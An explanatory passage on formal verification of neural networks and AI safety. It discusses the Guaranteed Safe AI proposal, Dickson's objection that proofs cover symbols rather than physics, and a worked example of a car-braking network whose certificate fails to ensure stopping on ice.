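Engineers can specify richer properties when the inputs have a clear meaning. For a collision-avoidance network, they can state which advice is acceptable at a given distance and speed. The competition's new specification language, VNN-LIB 2.0, can also express non-linear conditions and properties that involve several networks at once. Its formal grammar removes another source of error, because each tool had its own parser for the old language and the parsers differed slightly in what they accepted. Properties of photographs are harder to write, since nobody has a formula for the set of images that show a pedestrian.

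### From a certificate to a claim about safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes using proofs to support a much larger claim, that a powerful AI system is safe. The safety case would have three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* provides a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

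Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote that proposal, suggested in 2023 that we might not need to verify large networks at all. Instead, AI tools would extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof. The machine-written proofs of 2026 make the second half of this plan more plausible, but they don't show that anyone can turn a language model into such code.

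Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, while the dangers are physical. He considers models of the physical world too rough, and data about its current state too incomplete, to support strong guarantees about what an AI system will do there.

Suppose a network controls the brakes of a car that drives at up to 20 metres per second. A verifier proves that the network commands full braking whenever its input reports an obstacle within 40 metres. The claim about the car is that it never hits a stationary obstacle that first comes into view more than 40 metres away.

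| Step in the argument | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The network's formula gives "brake" for every such input | The certificate |
| The car's computer gives the same answer | The certificate, if it covers rounding on that computer |
| The sensor reports every obstacle and its distance correctly | Tests of the sensor |
| Full braking stops the car within 40 metres | Physics and measurements of the road |

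If the brakes slow the car by 6 metres per second every second, it stops after 20²/(2 × 6) ≈ 33 metres. If ice reduces that rate to 2, the car needs 100 metres and hits the obstacle. The certificate is still true, because it concerns only the command.

Dickson's objection applies to the last two steps. Dalrymple and colleagues would let the world model include uncertainty, such as any deceleration between 2 and 8. The proof attempt would then fail, and the engineers would learn before any accident that braking has to start at 100 metres. But the range from 2 to 8 is itself an assumption, and like the input ranges that engineers give to Astrée, it needs evidence from outside the proof. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, likewise assume that assuring safety requires regulated processes and clear accountability as well as verification techniques.

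For large language models, even the first step is missing, because nobody knows how to write down the set of harmful effects a text might have. Existing certificates therefore support the guaranteed-safe proposal mainly where the network is small and its inputs are physical quantities.

One way to use them with a larger system is to let the large network propose actions that a small, verified controller can override. The proof then has to cover only the controller and the situations in which it takes over. The controller must take over early enough for its action to work, so in the example it would need information about the ice.
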